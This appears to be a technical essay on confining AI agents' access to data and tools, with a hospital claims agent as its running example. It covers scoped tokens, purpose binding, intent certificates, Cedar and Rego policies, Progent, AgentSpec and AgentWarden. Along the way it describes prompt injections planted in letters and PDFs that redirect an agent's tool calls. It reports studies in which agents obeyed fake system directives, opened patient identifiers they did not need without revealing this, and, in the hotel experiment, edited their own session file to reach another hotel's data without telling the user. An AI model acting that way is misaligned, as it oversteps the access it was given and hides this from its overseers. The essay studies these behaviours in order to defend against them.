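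The six cyber agencies recommend giving the agent a separate identity. The agent may then do only U ∩ N, where U is what the clerk may do and N is what the hospital allows the agent to do. For example, the clerk may call `change_claim`, but the agent cannot call it on her behalf unless the hospital has also allowed the agent to do so. This arrangement adds a second set of permissions to maintain, and a mistake in either set can cause a false denial.

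A shared service account also creates the conditions for a confused deputy, a privileged program that somebody leads into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing data.

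The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. The claims agent could fail in the same way without anyone attacking the system. Suppose it uses a service account that can open every record, and a clerk asks for a summary of everything relevant to claim 4471. The agent reads the psychotherapy notes, which the clerk could not have opened herself, and includes them in the summary.

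Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would hand the compiler a capability for her own output file. She would have no capability for the billing file, so she could not direct the compiler to it. For an agent, a scoped token, which is a credential limited to specified actions and resources, can serve a similar purpose.

### The Stochastic Deputy

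Even an agent that uses only its user's rights can misuse them. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in hotel management software operated by Fandaqah, where three of the four authors work. Fandaqah's customers share one database, and each hotel is a tenant, meaning its data should stay separate from other hotels' data. Some users manage several hotels.

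In the usual design, a tool such as `get_reservations` takes a hotel's number as an argument, and the server checks that the user may see that hotel. This works for ordinary software because the program's code determines the number. With an agent, the model chooses the number after reading text that may include an outsider's instructions. If the user manages thirty hotels, one successful prompt injection can reach the data of all thirty, because the user is allowed to see each of them and the server's check will pass every time.

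Baig and colleagues call such an agent a stochastic deputy. It holds more authority than the request needs, its choices are not fully predictable, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. They conclude that security should not depend on the agent choosing correctly. Their design has five parts:

1. No tool accepts an argument that could widen access to another tenant. `get_reservations` takes a status, a date and a limit on the number of results, but no hotel number.
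2. The server learns which hotels the user may see from a token that the identity provider has signed. It ignores any claim about identity elsewhere in the request.
3. Software below the tools adds a hotel filter to every database query.
4. The filter also covers linked tables. About two-fifths of the links that the researchers examined crossed from one hotel to another at least once. In the worst case, 15.7% of rows did so, and every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number.
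5. One function masks personal data in all tool results before they leave the server.

The system masks data at a single point because it has dozens of tools and will gain more. If each tool did its own masking, a programmer could forget to include it in the next one. The shared function covers new tools automatically, and the company has deliberately provided no way to switch it off. It masks contact details and reduces dates of birth to a year, but leaves guests' names visible because a receptionist who asks who is arriving today needs them. In a test on 500 random records, no telephone number, email address or full date of birth got through. But the function works by column name, so it can miss personal data in a column whose name does not indicate its content.

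The researchers tested the first part of the design in 373 trials on eight model configurations. The agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels but was working on only one. In some trials, the user gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as comparing properties. The researchers counted a leak if the server's log showed that the agent had received another hotel's data.

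| Version of the tool | Trials with the plausible request | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a hotel number, which the server checks | 41 | 26 |
| Takes no hotel number | 56 | 12, all by changing the session's hotel outside the tool |
| Takes a hotel number, with a rule against other hotels in the prompt | 33 | 0 |

When the tool took a hotel number and the prompt contained no rule, the agent tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server allowed every attempt. In the other 15 trials, which used three versions of GPT-5.6, the agent declined. Responses to injected commands also varied widely by model. With this version of the tool, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed a fake system directive in all 18 of their trials, while Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models never did.

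When the tool had no hotel-number argument, it returned data only for the hotel recorded in the session. The 12 leaks occurred because the test stored that hotel in an ordinary file, which some agents edited through a command line before calling the tool again. None of them told the user. Removing the argument is therefore not enough if the agent can rewrite its own credentials. The company's real server uses signed tokens, and it rejected all seven types of missing, altered or forged credential that the researchers tried.

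The prompt rule also prevented every leak in 33 trials, but the true leak rate could still be as high as 10%. The trials used only Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, which had also resisted the injected commands. The rule might have done worse on GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini.

The researchers argue, under stated assumptions, that the five parts together keep an agent within its user's hotels, but they have not formally proved it. One assumption is that all data passes through the checks. The researchers found no exception among the company's tools, and queries for one real user returned no data from outside that user's hotels. But the live system applies the hotel filter in application code, so any query that bypasses the filter could read every hotel's data. In a stronger version, the database blocks such queries, but the researchers have run that version on MySQL, the live system's database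 software, only in a local copy.

### A role that covers thousands of files

Suppose the clerk's role lets her read 6,000 claim files, but her current task concerns only claim 4471. Under the role's rules, the agent may read any of the 6,000, so filtering retrieval by role does not help. A Security Context helps only if the software narrows the context's data scope to this claim instead of copying the role's scope.

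Baig and colleagues' design has the same limit, which they acknowledge. It restricts the agent to the hotels its credential covers, but not to the one the user is working on. When a tool needs one of several hotels, the agent picks from a list of those the user may see, and could pick the wrong one. That query would look the same as a correct one in the company's log. The tool without a hotel number did better in the experiment because each session specified a single hotel.

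Role-based access control faced this objection in a 2008 comment that NIST quotes. According to the comment, a doctor who wants to read a patient's chart must have the role of doctor and also be that patient's attending doctor. NIST replies that the "only if" in the 1992 rules leaves room for such a condition, but that designers have to decide how to implement it.

Roles are useful mainly because they change slowly while people come and go. The hospital could create a separate role for every claim, since Sandhu and colleagues allow permissions as narrow as read access to one file. But a role that exists for one afternoon loses this advantage, and the hospital would soon have thousands of them.

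A more practical design keeps the clerk's role as an outer limit and adds a condition for each task. When the clerk assigns the claim, the hospital's software could issue a token scoped to claim 4471. The tools would no longer accept a claim number as input, because the server would read it from the token. The agent could then do only what the clerk's rights, its own rights and the grant for this task all allow (U ∩ N ∩ G). This would also prevent mistakes such as transposed digits, since the agent would not enter the number.

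The token can also be too narrow. The insurer's query might refer to an earlier operation on the same knee, which the hospital billed under another claim. The agent would need that file, so refusing access would be a false denial, and the clerk would have to widen the grant. For routine queries, the hospital can reduce the problem by including linked claims in the token from the start. This is much harder for a fraud review, because the agent has to compare hundreds of claims and nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter, so the hospital would have to define the agent's access by the reason for the search.

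## Binding an agent to the purpose of its task

Purpose binding ties the agent's access and actions to a stated purpose, so that the enforcement layer refuses the same access for a different purpose. However, people use the word "purpose" for three different things:

- A **legal purpose** is a reason for which the law lets the hospital use personal data, such as obtaining payment.
- A **purpose label** is a mark on a piece of data that lists the uses the hospital allows for it.
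- A **requested task** is what a user has just asked the agent to do, such as answering the insurer's query about claim 4471.

An action can satisfy some of these and violate another. If the agent opens the bill for claim 4417 by mistake, it is still working to obtain payment, and the bill's label allows use for payment. The call is wrong only because it falls outside the requested task. If the clerk asks for a list of knee patients who might buy a rehabilitation programme, every call may serve her request, but the hospital would struggle to defend the search legally. Software that binds the agent to her requests would block the agent from opening the wrong bill but allow the sales search.

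### Purpose labels in databases

Database researchers worked on purpose labels long before language models could use tools. In *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues argued that protecting privacy should be a basic function of a database, much as confidentiality is a duty of a doctor. According to eWeek, each piece of data in this IBM design carries a policy that specifies why the organisation collected it, who may receive it and how long the organisation may keep it. A prototype could also compare the organisation's policy with the preferences of the person supplying the data, according to another eWeek article.

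Byun and Li developed the idea into an access control model in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*. An organisation can attach several intended purposes to a data element and explicitly prohibit others. In the model's simplest form, a query for purpose *p* may read element *d* only if p ∈ A(d) and p ∉ F(d), where A(d) is the set of allowed purposes and F(d) the set of forbidden ones. The hospital might allow surgical notes to be used for treatment and payment, but forbid the use of psychotherapy notes for payment. Prohibitions are useful when an allowed purpose is broad. For example, the hospital could allow patients' telephone numbers to be used for "administration" but forbid their use for marketing.

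The database also needs the purpose of each query. Some later systems inferred it from the application that sent the query, and returned an empty value for any forbidden cell. Inferring the purpose this way works if the billing program only does billing. An agent may answer insurers, review fraud and book appointments through one application, so the application's name doesn't identify the purpose. The agent could declare a purpose itself, but an instruction hidden in a document could change the declaration.

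### Access that never appears in the answer

A label can show that the hospital may use a record for payment, but not that a particular reply needs it. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested whether medical agents open only what a task needs. They created records for 100 synthetic patients and gave the agents three tools. One tool returned direct identifiers, such as names, addresses and social security numbers, and its description restricted it to tasks that explicitly required them. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. Four of the nine tasks, such as looking up a patient's record number, required identifiers, while the other five, such as checking for drug interactions, did not.

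The researchers replaced each identifier with a traceable fake value, called a canary, and searched for these values in the agent's final answer. They counted silent access when an agent opened identifiers its task didn't need but no canary appeared in the answer. The system prompt contained no privacy rule, a short rule, a strict hospital policy or, as a worst case, an instruction to gather everything. The requests ranged from a plain question to versions that claimed an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy rules, or falsely stated that every tool call had approval. The researchers ran 374,000 trials on five models, testing three of them with five sets of wording.

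The table covers the tasks that needed no identifiers. It averages the results over all seven types of request and leaves out the worst-case prompt.

| Model | Opened identifiers | Opened them silently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the requests were meant to provoke unnecessary access, so these averages probably overstate access in ordinary use. When asked a plain question, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS opened identifiers in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials, and silent access fell to zero when the prompt contained either privacy rule. The false claim of approval raised the access rate to between 43% and 76%.

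Under the strict policy, the same three models still opened identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In 48% to 93% of those cases, depending on the model, the answer contained no trace of the identifiers. The claims agent could likewise open the psychotherapy notes and then write a faultless reply about the knee, and a clerk who checked only the reply would approve it.

The extra access did not clearly improve the answers, although the two models that graded them often disagreed. Privacy rules in the prompt also had a downside, as Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups that tasks required under the short rule.

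Lee and colleagues then tested checks that ran before the tool did, using 1,356 unnecessary and 3,832 necessary calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the strict policy. When DeepSeek judged its own calls, it allowed 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and refused 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed none of the unnecessary calls and refused 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors, but this was inevitable because it used the scoring labels. The two models also received the criterion behind those labels, so their results are a best case.

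Lee and colleagues conclude that a fixed rule is enough when the hospital knows the type of task, and that a model is needed only when software must work out the user's intention from free text. They also point out that real records are messier than their test data because clinical notes often contain names. Access that they count as unnecessary is not always illegal, since HIPAA's minimum necessary standard exempts treatment. They therefore describe a check on every call as a stricter rule that a hospital may choose to impose on agents.

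### The intent certificate

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a way to turn a free-text request into limits that software can enforce. Their system issues an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the user's current request justifies. It works in five steps:

1. **Derive the certificate.** A server takes the request only from the authenticated user's own message. Attachments, search results, tool results and the agent's memory cannot add authority. Rules, a model or both classify the request, for example as reading, updating, deleting or exporting. The certificate lists the allowed and forbidden classes, limits on records and effects, a confidence score and an expiry time. It is valid only for that user, application and access key.
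2. **Narrow the tool list.** The server starts with the tools that the agent's standing permissions allow and removes those the request does not justify. The model sees only the remaining tools.
3. **Check each call.** The server compares the tool's class, the records named in the arguments and a cautious estimate of the call's effect with the certificate. If any of them falls outside it, the server refuses the call or asks the user to clarify.
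4. **Decide how the action proceeds.** A low-risk call runs at once if confidence is high. Other calls become drafts, go through a preview that calculates their impact, or wait for confirmation.
5. **End the certificate.** It expires after a set time. Zhu and Wang also want certificates to expire after a number of turns or once the action is complete.

The central rule is that the policy for a session is never more permissive than the static policy, meaning the standing permissions that apply whatever the task. For a request *u* and an application *a*, this is written:

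P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

The rule follows because narrowing can only remove tools, and each call must pass both the static check and the certificate check. The static policy roughly corresponds to what both the clerk and the agent may do (U ∩ N), and the certificate supplies the grant for the task (G). If the static policy withholds `export_records`, even an attacker who controls the classifier cannot obtain it through a certificate.

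However, the rule does not guarantee that the agent stays within the request. A faulty certificate that covered all 6,000 of the clerk's claims would still comply with the static policy. The agent is confined to the request only if the certificate is no broader than the request and the estimate of each call's effect covers everything the call does. A `send_to_insurer` tool that secretly sends a copy to an outside contractor would break the second condition, even if the certificate were accurate.

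### A certificate for claim 4471

Suppose the clerk writes, "Answer the insurer's query about claim 4471." Her message identifies the claim and implies a recipient but does not mention the bill or the surgical notes. The insurer's letter may list the documents the insurer wants, but the letter is an attachment, so it cannot widen the certificate's scope.

The hospital can fill this gap with its standard protocol for routine queries. Zhu and Wang allow a certificate to come from a classifier or from a fixed step in an application. The clerk could choose "reply to insurer" on a form and enter the claim number, and the protocol would limit the agent to the bill, the surgical notes and the insurer named on the claim. The server would then handle calls as follows.

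| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_bill` for claim 4471 | Runs | The bill is within the limits |
| `read_bill` for claim 4417 | Refused | The claim is outside the limits |
| `read_record` for the surgical notes | Runs | The notes are within the limits |
| `read_record` for the whole file | Refused | The file includes psychotherapy notes |
| `change_claim` | Hidden, and refused if called | The request does not justify an update |
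| `send_to_insurer`, to the insurer on the claim | Waits for review | Sending data out is a higher-risk action |
| `send_to_insurer`, to an address in the letter | Refused | The recipient is outside the limits |

The certificate does not determine what the reply may contain. If an earlier permitted call returned the line about the antidepressant, the agent could include that line in a message to the right insurer, and the server would treat the message as consistent with the request. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that defending against attacks on details within an authorised action requires a record of where the data came from.

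### What the certificate achieved in tests

Zhu and Wang first tested the enforcement itself, without a language model, on 176 synthetic tasks, of which 102 were legitimate and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. With only the static policy, every attack or ambiguous task left an unjustified high-risk tool visible or led the system to accept an improper action, but none did with certificates that the researchers had written themselves. The share of legitimate tasks completed without review stayed at 43% with the certificates, but the system asked for clarification in 14% of legitimate tasks.

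This test shows that the server correctly applies a correct certificate, but not that certificates prevented harm. The static policy alone also let no unsafe action take effect, because it already turned risky changes into drafts.

Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, then wrote the certificates and chose the calls in 306 end-to-end trials. No unsafe action took effect in the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests. But the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts, at rates of 9% to 27% depending on the model. Twenty-four of these contained a larger amount than the user had requested. In the other 16, a misleading tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record.

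Zhu and Wang count an unsafe draft as authority that the system should not have accepted. Although the draft has not yet harmed anyone, it takes up a reviewer's time, and the reviewer may approve it.

In the 108 legitimate trials, the agents completed none of the tasks without review. They produced acceptable drafts in 36 trials, and most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed call. Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules limiting amounts and records. This removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the acceptable drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote those rules after seeing the failures, so the rules might do worse on new tasks.

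The trials also did not include runs of the same models without certificates, so they cannot establish how much of the safety came from the certificates and how much from holding changes as drafts.

### Leases that record where each value came from

A certificate limits which values a call may contain. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that also controls where each value may come from. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named software repository. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. A list of banned destinations would not help if the attacker's repository looked legitimate. IntentCap refuses the call to that repository because a PDF may never supply a repository's name.

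The system assigns each part of an action to one of four sources:

| Source | What it may supply | Example for claim 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Goal, chosen objects, destinations, approvals | The claim and its insurer |
| Workflow instructions | Procedure | The hospital's protocol for replies |
| Tool definitions | Format of the call, scope of the credential | The arguments of `send_to_insurer` |
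| Results and files | Observed values | The amount on the bill |

A language model combines these into a lease, which permits a specific operation on specific objects, with a usage limit and an expiry condition. Ordinary code then checks that each value came from the right source and that the lease does not exceed the user's authority. A lease can expire after a single use, so permission to send one reply would not allow a second. If the agent delegates part of its work, the lease for that part must be narrower than the agent's own.

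Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four public benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate actions. When the researchers stopped separating the four sources and treated them as one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events it should have refused.

These results are promising, but a replay of recorded events is easier to defend against than a live attack, because nobody adapts to the defence. Zheng and colleagues left end-to-end attacks, adaptive attacks and the delay caused by checking to future work. The zero for IntentCap therefore cannot be compared with the 40 unsafe drafts in Zhu and Wang's trials, where models wrote the certificates and calls as the task ran.

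### What the agent may keep

When an agent saves notes, summaries or plans, information it needed for one task can remain available for others. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent may inspect as evidence from what it may keep. For example, if a user asks whether she has a meeting reminder, the agent may need to read a message containing a sender, a place and a telephone number, but it needs to keep only the yes-or-no answer.

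Purpose IR translates the user's request into a small program before the agent's results reach its saved state. (IR stands for intermediate representation, a form between the request and the code that runs.) A language model reads only the request and proposes what information the task needs. Ordinary code turns the proposal into a graph of steps and rejects invalid ones. Steps that gather evidence may look at the original material, but later steps receive only their results. The system then builds the saved state from the declared outputs and discards the rest.

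This design has a property that the researchers call purpose noninterference. If two observations give the same results at every evidence step that feeds an output, the facts in the saved state must also be the same. For example, if the clerk asks whether the insurer has paid claim 4471, two patient files with the same payment status would produce the same saved answer, even if their psychotherapy notes differed. The proof assumes that the evidence steps extract the values the program specifies, and that the software runs the program predictably and saves only its declared outputs. The proof holds even if the program doesn't match the user's request, so the researchers measured such errors separately.

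Chen and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 cases from three frameworks for building agents. They measured whether the saved state excluded unauthorised information and whether it retained the result the task needed. The second measure is narrower than task success because it does not cover the rest of the agent's work. They also removed or changed individual parts of the system.

| Version | Excluded unauthorised information | Retained the needed result | Both |
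|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Could not return to the original material for a missing value | 99.8% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Saved more than the declared outputs | 34.9% | 71.2% | 24.2% |
| No limit on the number of values returned | 98.8% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Flat list of outputs instead of a graph | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Most of the useful results come from being able to go back for missing values, and most of the privacy comes from the restriction to declared outputs. The graph made no difference because none of these tasks required the system to combine several values. The best alternative with comparable privacy, an adaptation of the information-flow system Fides, achieved both goals in 55.8% of cases.

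In a separate test of 300 requests that did require combined values, a 0.8-billion-parameter model led to the correct program in 194 cases and a 27-billion-parameter model in 288. None of the errors released unauthorised information. At least in this test, a misread request therefore seems more likely to lose a result than to leak data.

Chen and colleagues also applied the system to 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy-sensitive actions. A model classified 77.3% of the resulting actions as both private and helpful, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method. However, 13.4% failed the privacy test. Fides had fewer privacy failures but was helpful much less often.

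Purpose IR limits what remains after the agent has looked at the data. It would not stop the claims agent from opening psychotherapy notes, so a hospital would still need a check on each read.

### Can software enforce a purpose?

The argument that it can has four premises:

1. Somebody can express the task as limits that software can check, such as the records, recipients and effects it covers.
2. Those limits come from a source that neither the agent nor an outsider can alter.
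3. Each call reveals enough information to compare it with the limits.
4. Every call passes through the check.

If these premises hold, no action outside the limits can take effect. Any enforcement layer requires the last premise, complete mediation. The main objections to enforcing purpose concern the other three premises.

A tool call does not reveal its purpose. A call to `read_bill` for claim 4471 looks the same whether the agent is answering the insurer or looking for customers for a rehabilitation programme. None of these systems can detect a motive, so they enforce limits on records, recipients and effects instead. Those limits are a good substitute when misuse would require different records or a different recipient, but a poor one when it would require the same ones. Zhu and Wang accept that a certificate does not prove that every later use of the data serves a proper purpose. Limits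 on what the agent may send and keep reduce the problem, because a list of potential customers is of little use until somebody receives it.

Requests are also often vague. "Sort out claim 4471" could mean replying to the insurer, correcting a code or cancelling the bill. A system that asks for clarification remains safe, but a clerk who has to answer a question before every task may find it quicker to do the work herself. Forms with fixed limits avoid this problem for routine work but are less helpful for unusual requests, where an agent's flexibility is most valuable.

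The most serious practical weakness is that a model often has to infer the purpose when there is no form. Zhu and Wang tested three models on 55 requests each. The models identified the general type of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the correct limits on records in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B, which was best at identifying the limits, also marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution. Server rules can correct that last error by listing the risky tools, but they can't reliably restore a limit the model left out, and the static policy won't block the extra records if the clerk has access to them. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, as the larger model did in Chen and colleagues' test, but a hospital would need to measure this on its own requests.

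The remaining objection is that a narrow grant prevents legitimate discovery, such as following up an earlier operation on the same knee. Zhu and Wang answer this by dividing such work into separate certificates. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete one, the agent first receives permission to search and show the results. It receives permission to delete only after the user has chosen a record. This works well for changes, where the harm would come at the end, but less well for privacy, because opening a patient's file can itself be the harm, as silent access shows.

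A fraud review would need a compromise. The hospital could let the agent read the billing codes for all claims from a given quarter and keep only the claim numbers of suspicious ones, but require a new grant before the agent opened any medical record. The agent would then miss fraud that is visible only in the surgical notes. To find those cases too, the hospital would have to let the agent read the notes of many patients whose claims are honest, and somebody would have to decide whether the review justifies that.

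## Controlling which tools an agent can use and how

The hospital's decisions about roles and purposes take effect only when the agent requests a tool. Tool control limits which tools an agent can call, with which arguments and on which targets. For claim 4471, it turns "reply to the insurer" into conditions that ordinary code can test on each call.

### From coarse limits to fine ones

The forms of tool control differ in how much of a call they examine.

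| Form | Example for claim 4471 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a tool | The model's list of tools omits `export_records` | The model may still request the tool if it learns or guesses the name |
| Allowlist | Only `read_bill`, `read_record` and `send_to_insurer` can run | A permitted tool can run on any claim |
| Limits on arguments and targets | `read_bill` runs only for claim 4471 | Repeated calls, and improper content in a valid call |
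| Scoped token | The billing system accepts a credential that covers only this bill and expires at noon | Other systems that accept a broader login |
| Budget | One message to the insurer and at most ten reads | A single harmful call within the budget |
| Draft | `change_claim` prepares a correction that needs a second step to take effect | A reviewer who approves a bad draft |

Hiding a tool from an agent makes a mistaken call less likely, but the restriction is enforced only if software also refuses the call. With an allowlist, the software refuses calls to any tool not on the list, including tools the hospital installs later.

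Argument limits and scoped tokens can both restrict an agent to a single bill, but different software checks them. The enforcement layer checks the arguments before the call leaves, and the billing system checks the token when the call arrives, so the token still restricts a call that has bypassed the enforcement layer. A budget of ten reads needs a counter outside the model, because the eleventh read may look as proper as the first.

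### A policy for `send_to_insurer`

Suppose the hospital will let the agent send a message if it concerns the assigned claim, goes to the insurer's address on file, and carries no more than 2,000 kilobytes of attachments. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the rule could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal is Agent,
    action == Action::"send_to_insurer",
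    resource is Claim
)
when {
    resource == principal.assigned_claim &&
    context.recipient == resource.insurer_address &&
    context.attachment_kb <= 2000
};
```

The principal is the agent, the resource is the claim named in the call, and the context holds the call's other details. The hospital's software records the assigned claim when the clerk hands over the task, and takes the insurer's address from the claim record. It also measures the attachment rather than accepting the agent's figure.

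The layer would handle a proper call as follows:

1. The agent requests `send_to_insurer` for claim 4471, with the insurer's usual address and a 600-kilobyte copy of the operation note.
2. The layer looks up the assigned claim and the address on file, and passes them to Cedar with the details of the call.
3. The claim matches, the address matches, and 600 is below 2,000, so Cedar returns "Allow".
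4. The tool runs, or waits for a clerk if the hospital reviews outgoing messages.

Suppose a hidden line in the insurer's letter gives a different address, and the agent uses it. The claim and the size pass, but the address does not match, so the policy does not permit the call. No other policy does either, so Cedar returns "Deny". The layer returns the refusal to the agent, which can try again with the address on file.

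The policy works only if the address on file is correct. An agent that could change this address with `change_claim` could send documents anywhere, so the hospital has to prevent the agent from editing that field.

### Cedar and Rego

A policy language such as Cedar keeps rules like this one out of the application's code, so the hospital's privacy staff can read and change them without rewriting the agent. A Cedar policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who, which action and which resource) and optional conditions. Cedar returns "Deny" if any forbid policy applies or if no permit policy applies. Otherwise, it returns "Allow".

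AWS offers Cedar policies at a gateway in front of agents' tools. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The accompanying policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so John could not refund exactly $500. The slip is trivial, but it shows how a check that works perfectly can still wrongly deny a request if the written rule differs from the intended one.

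According to Cedar's documentation, the engine skips any policy that it cannot evaluate, for instance because a record lacks a field. Skipping a permit policy is safe because it only removes one route to approval, but skipping a forbid policy may let through a call that the policy was meant to block, if another policy permits it. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because one faulty policy could otherwise make an application refuse every request. The engine reports the errors, so a hospital that wants to fail closed can refuse the call whenever a forbid policy causes an error.

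Cedar's main attraction is that software can analyse its policies. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that translates them into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. A solver can cover every possible call, not just the few that testing tries. The hospital could use one to confirm that rewritten policies permit exactly what the old ones did.

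Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. An application sends the engine structured data, such as a tool call and its accompanying token, and must enforce the decision it gets back. Styra's *How to Write Your First Rules in Rego* traces the language to Datalog, an older language for querying data. A Rego rule for `send_to_insurer` would list the same three conditions and be true if all of them held. A query can also come back undefined, as an example in Open Policy Agent's documentation shows, and the layer should treat that as a refusal.

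Organisations already use Open Policy Agent for servers and cloud systems, so a hospital may have staff who know its policy language, Rego. *Cedar* (2024), a paper from the Cedar language's own developers, reports that Cedar performs far better than Rego and is at least as readable, though it describes the readability judgement as subjective. For one agent handling claims, the choice of language probably matters less than the accuracy of the facts supplied to the engine. A Cedar policy keeps no record of earlier calls, so if the hospital wants to limit the number of messages, the layer has to count them and include the total in the context.

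### Progent and AgentSpec

Unlike Cedar and Rego, the policy system in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) was designed for agents, specifically to control their tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message explaining the refusal so that the agent can try another way.

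The policy can also change during a task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The agent must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, but this only becomes clear once the agent reads the email. A language model therefore writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as results arrive.

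Those results may contain an attacker's instructions, so a solver compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, then the change is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and it takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and requires approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, limiting messages to that name is a narrowing. If a planted instruction leads the model to propose a rule for emailing the inbox to a stranger, that is an expansion. The set of permitted calls can therefore never grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

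*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that Progent's updates relied on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver in the revised version resolves much of this problem, but the guarantee now depends on whoever approves expansions. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions.

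An organisation can also set fixed rules that take priority over a task's policy. Progent checks the task's policy only for calls that the fixed rules do not cover, so a task cannot override a fixed prohibition or a fixed permission. If the hospital permanently allowed `read_record`, the policy for claim 4471 could no longer limit which records the agent read. The hospital would do better to put only prohibitions in the fixed rules.

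*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) controls agents with rules, each made up of a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response. One example rule applies before a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the user's family. Other responses stop the agent, run a set action, or have the model reconsider its plan. The software hooks into LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

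AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches, so it allows unforeseen tool calls, whereas Progent would block them. This makes AgentSpec easier to add to a working agent but a weaker choice for patient data. Its results also depend on how precisely someone writes the rules' conditions. In one test, hand-written rules caught over 90% of risky programs. In another, a hand-written rule stopped a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. A model-written rule banned pouring altogether, which would also have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

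### What each enforcement point misses

Suppose the claims agent can run code and writes a script that copies patient files directly from the database. A check in the agent's framework may detect only the request to run a script, not what the script will do. A gateway in front of the hospital's tools never receives the query, because the script bypasses it. The database does receive the query, but can refuse it only if the script's credential is limited to claim 4471. A network rule can block the connection, but it has to allow it if the agent needs the database for legitimate work, and it cannot distinguish one patient's file from another's.

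An agent can also disclose information improperly even when every call takes the proper route. If it puts a line from the psychotherapy notes into its reply to the insurer, the framework may have a record of where the line came from, provided it was built to keep one. The gateway and the messaging service receive a valid message to a valid address, and the network carries an encrypted connection to a permitted server. More checks at these three points would not help unless the message carried information about its sources.

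### AgentWarden

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* describes AgentWarden, a system that both hides tools and checks calls. It was built for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that offers at least 15 tools in every session, even if the user only wants a document summarised.

At the start of a session, AgentWarden classifies the task and writes a list of permitted tools into the agent's instructions. It also adds the remaining tools to a deny list in OpenClaw's configuration, so the agent cannot run them by guessing their names. A proxy between OpenClaw and the model inspects each requested call. Fixed rules block shell commands (which can run any program on the computer), the creation of sub-agents, and suspicious arguments such as paths to stored passwords. A small fine-tuned model judges most of the other calls.

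In 500 automated tasks, the proxy intercepted 447 calls and blocked 26.2% of them, including all 70 shell commands and all 8 attempts to create sub-agents. The fine-tuned model also blocked about 22 harmless file writes. Its training set had only 273 examples, 95% of which were calls that should be blocked.

AgentWarden had little effect on AgentDojo results. Attacks succeeded in 90.3% of cases without it and 88.9% with it, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by one percentage point. A likely reason for the small effect is that the attackers' goals needed the same tools as the users' tasks. If the user wants an email sent, the agent must have the email tool, and only a limit on the recipient can stop it from writing to a stranger. The developers instead attribute the small effect to the type of attack, which hides instructions in what tools return, while AgentWarden governs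 tool calls. That explanation is less likely because a successful attack of this kind normally ends in a tool call too.

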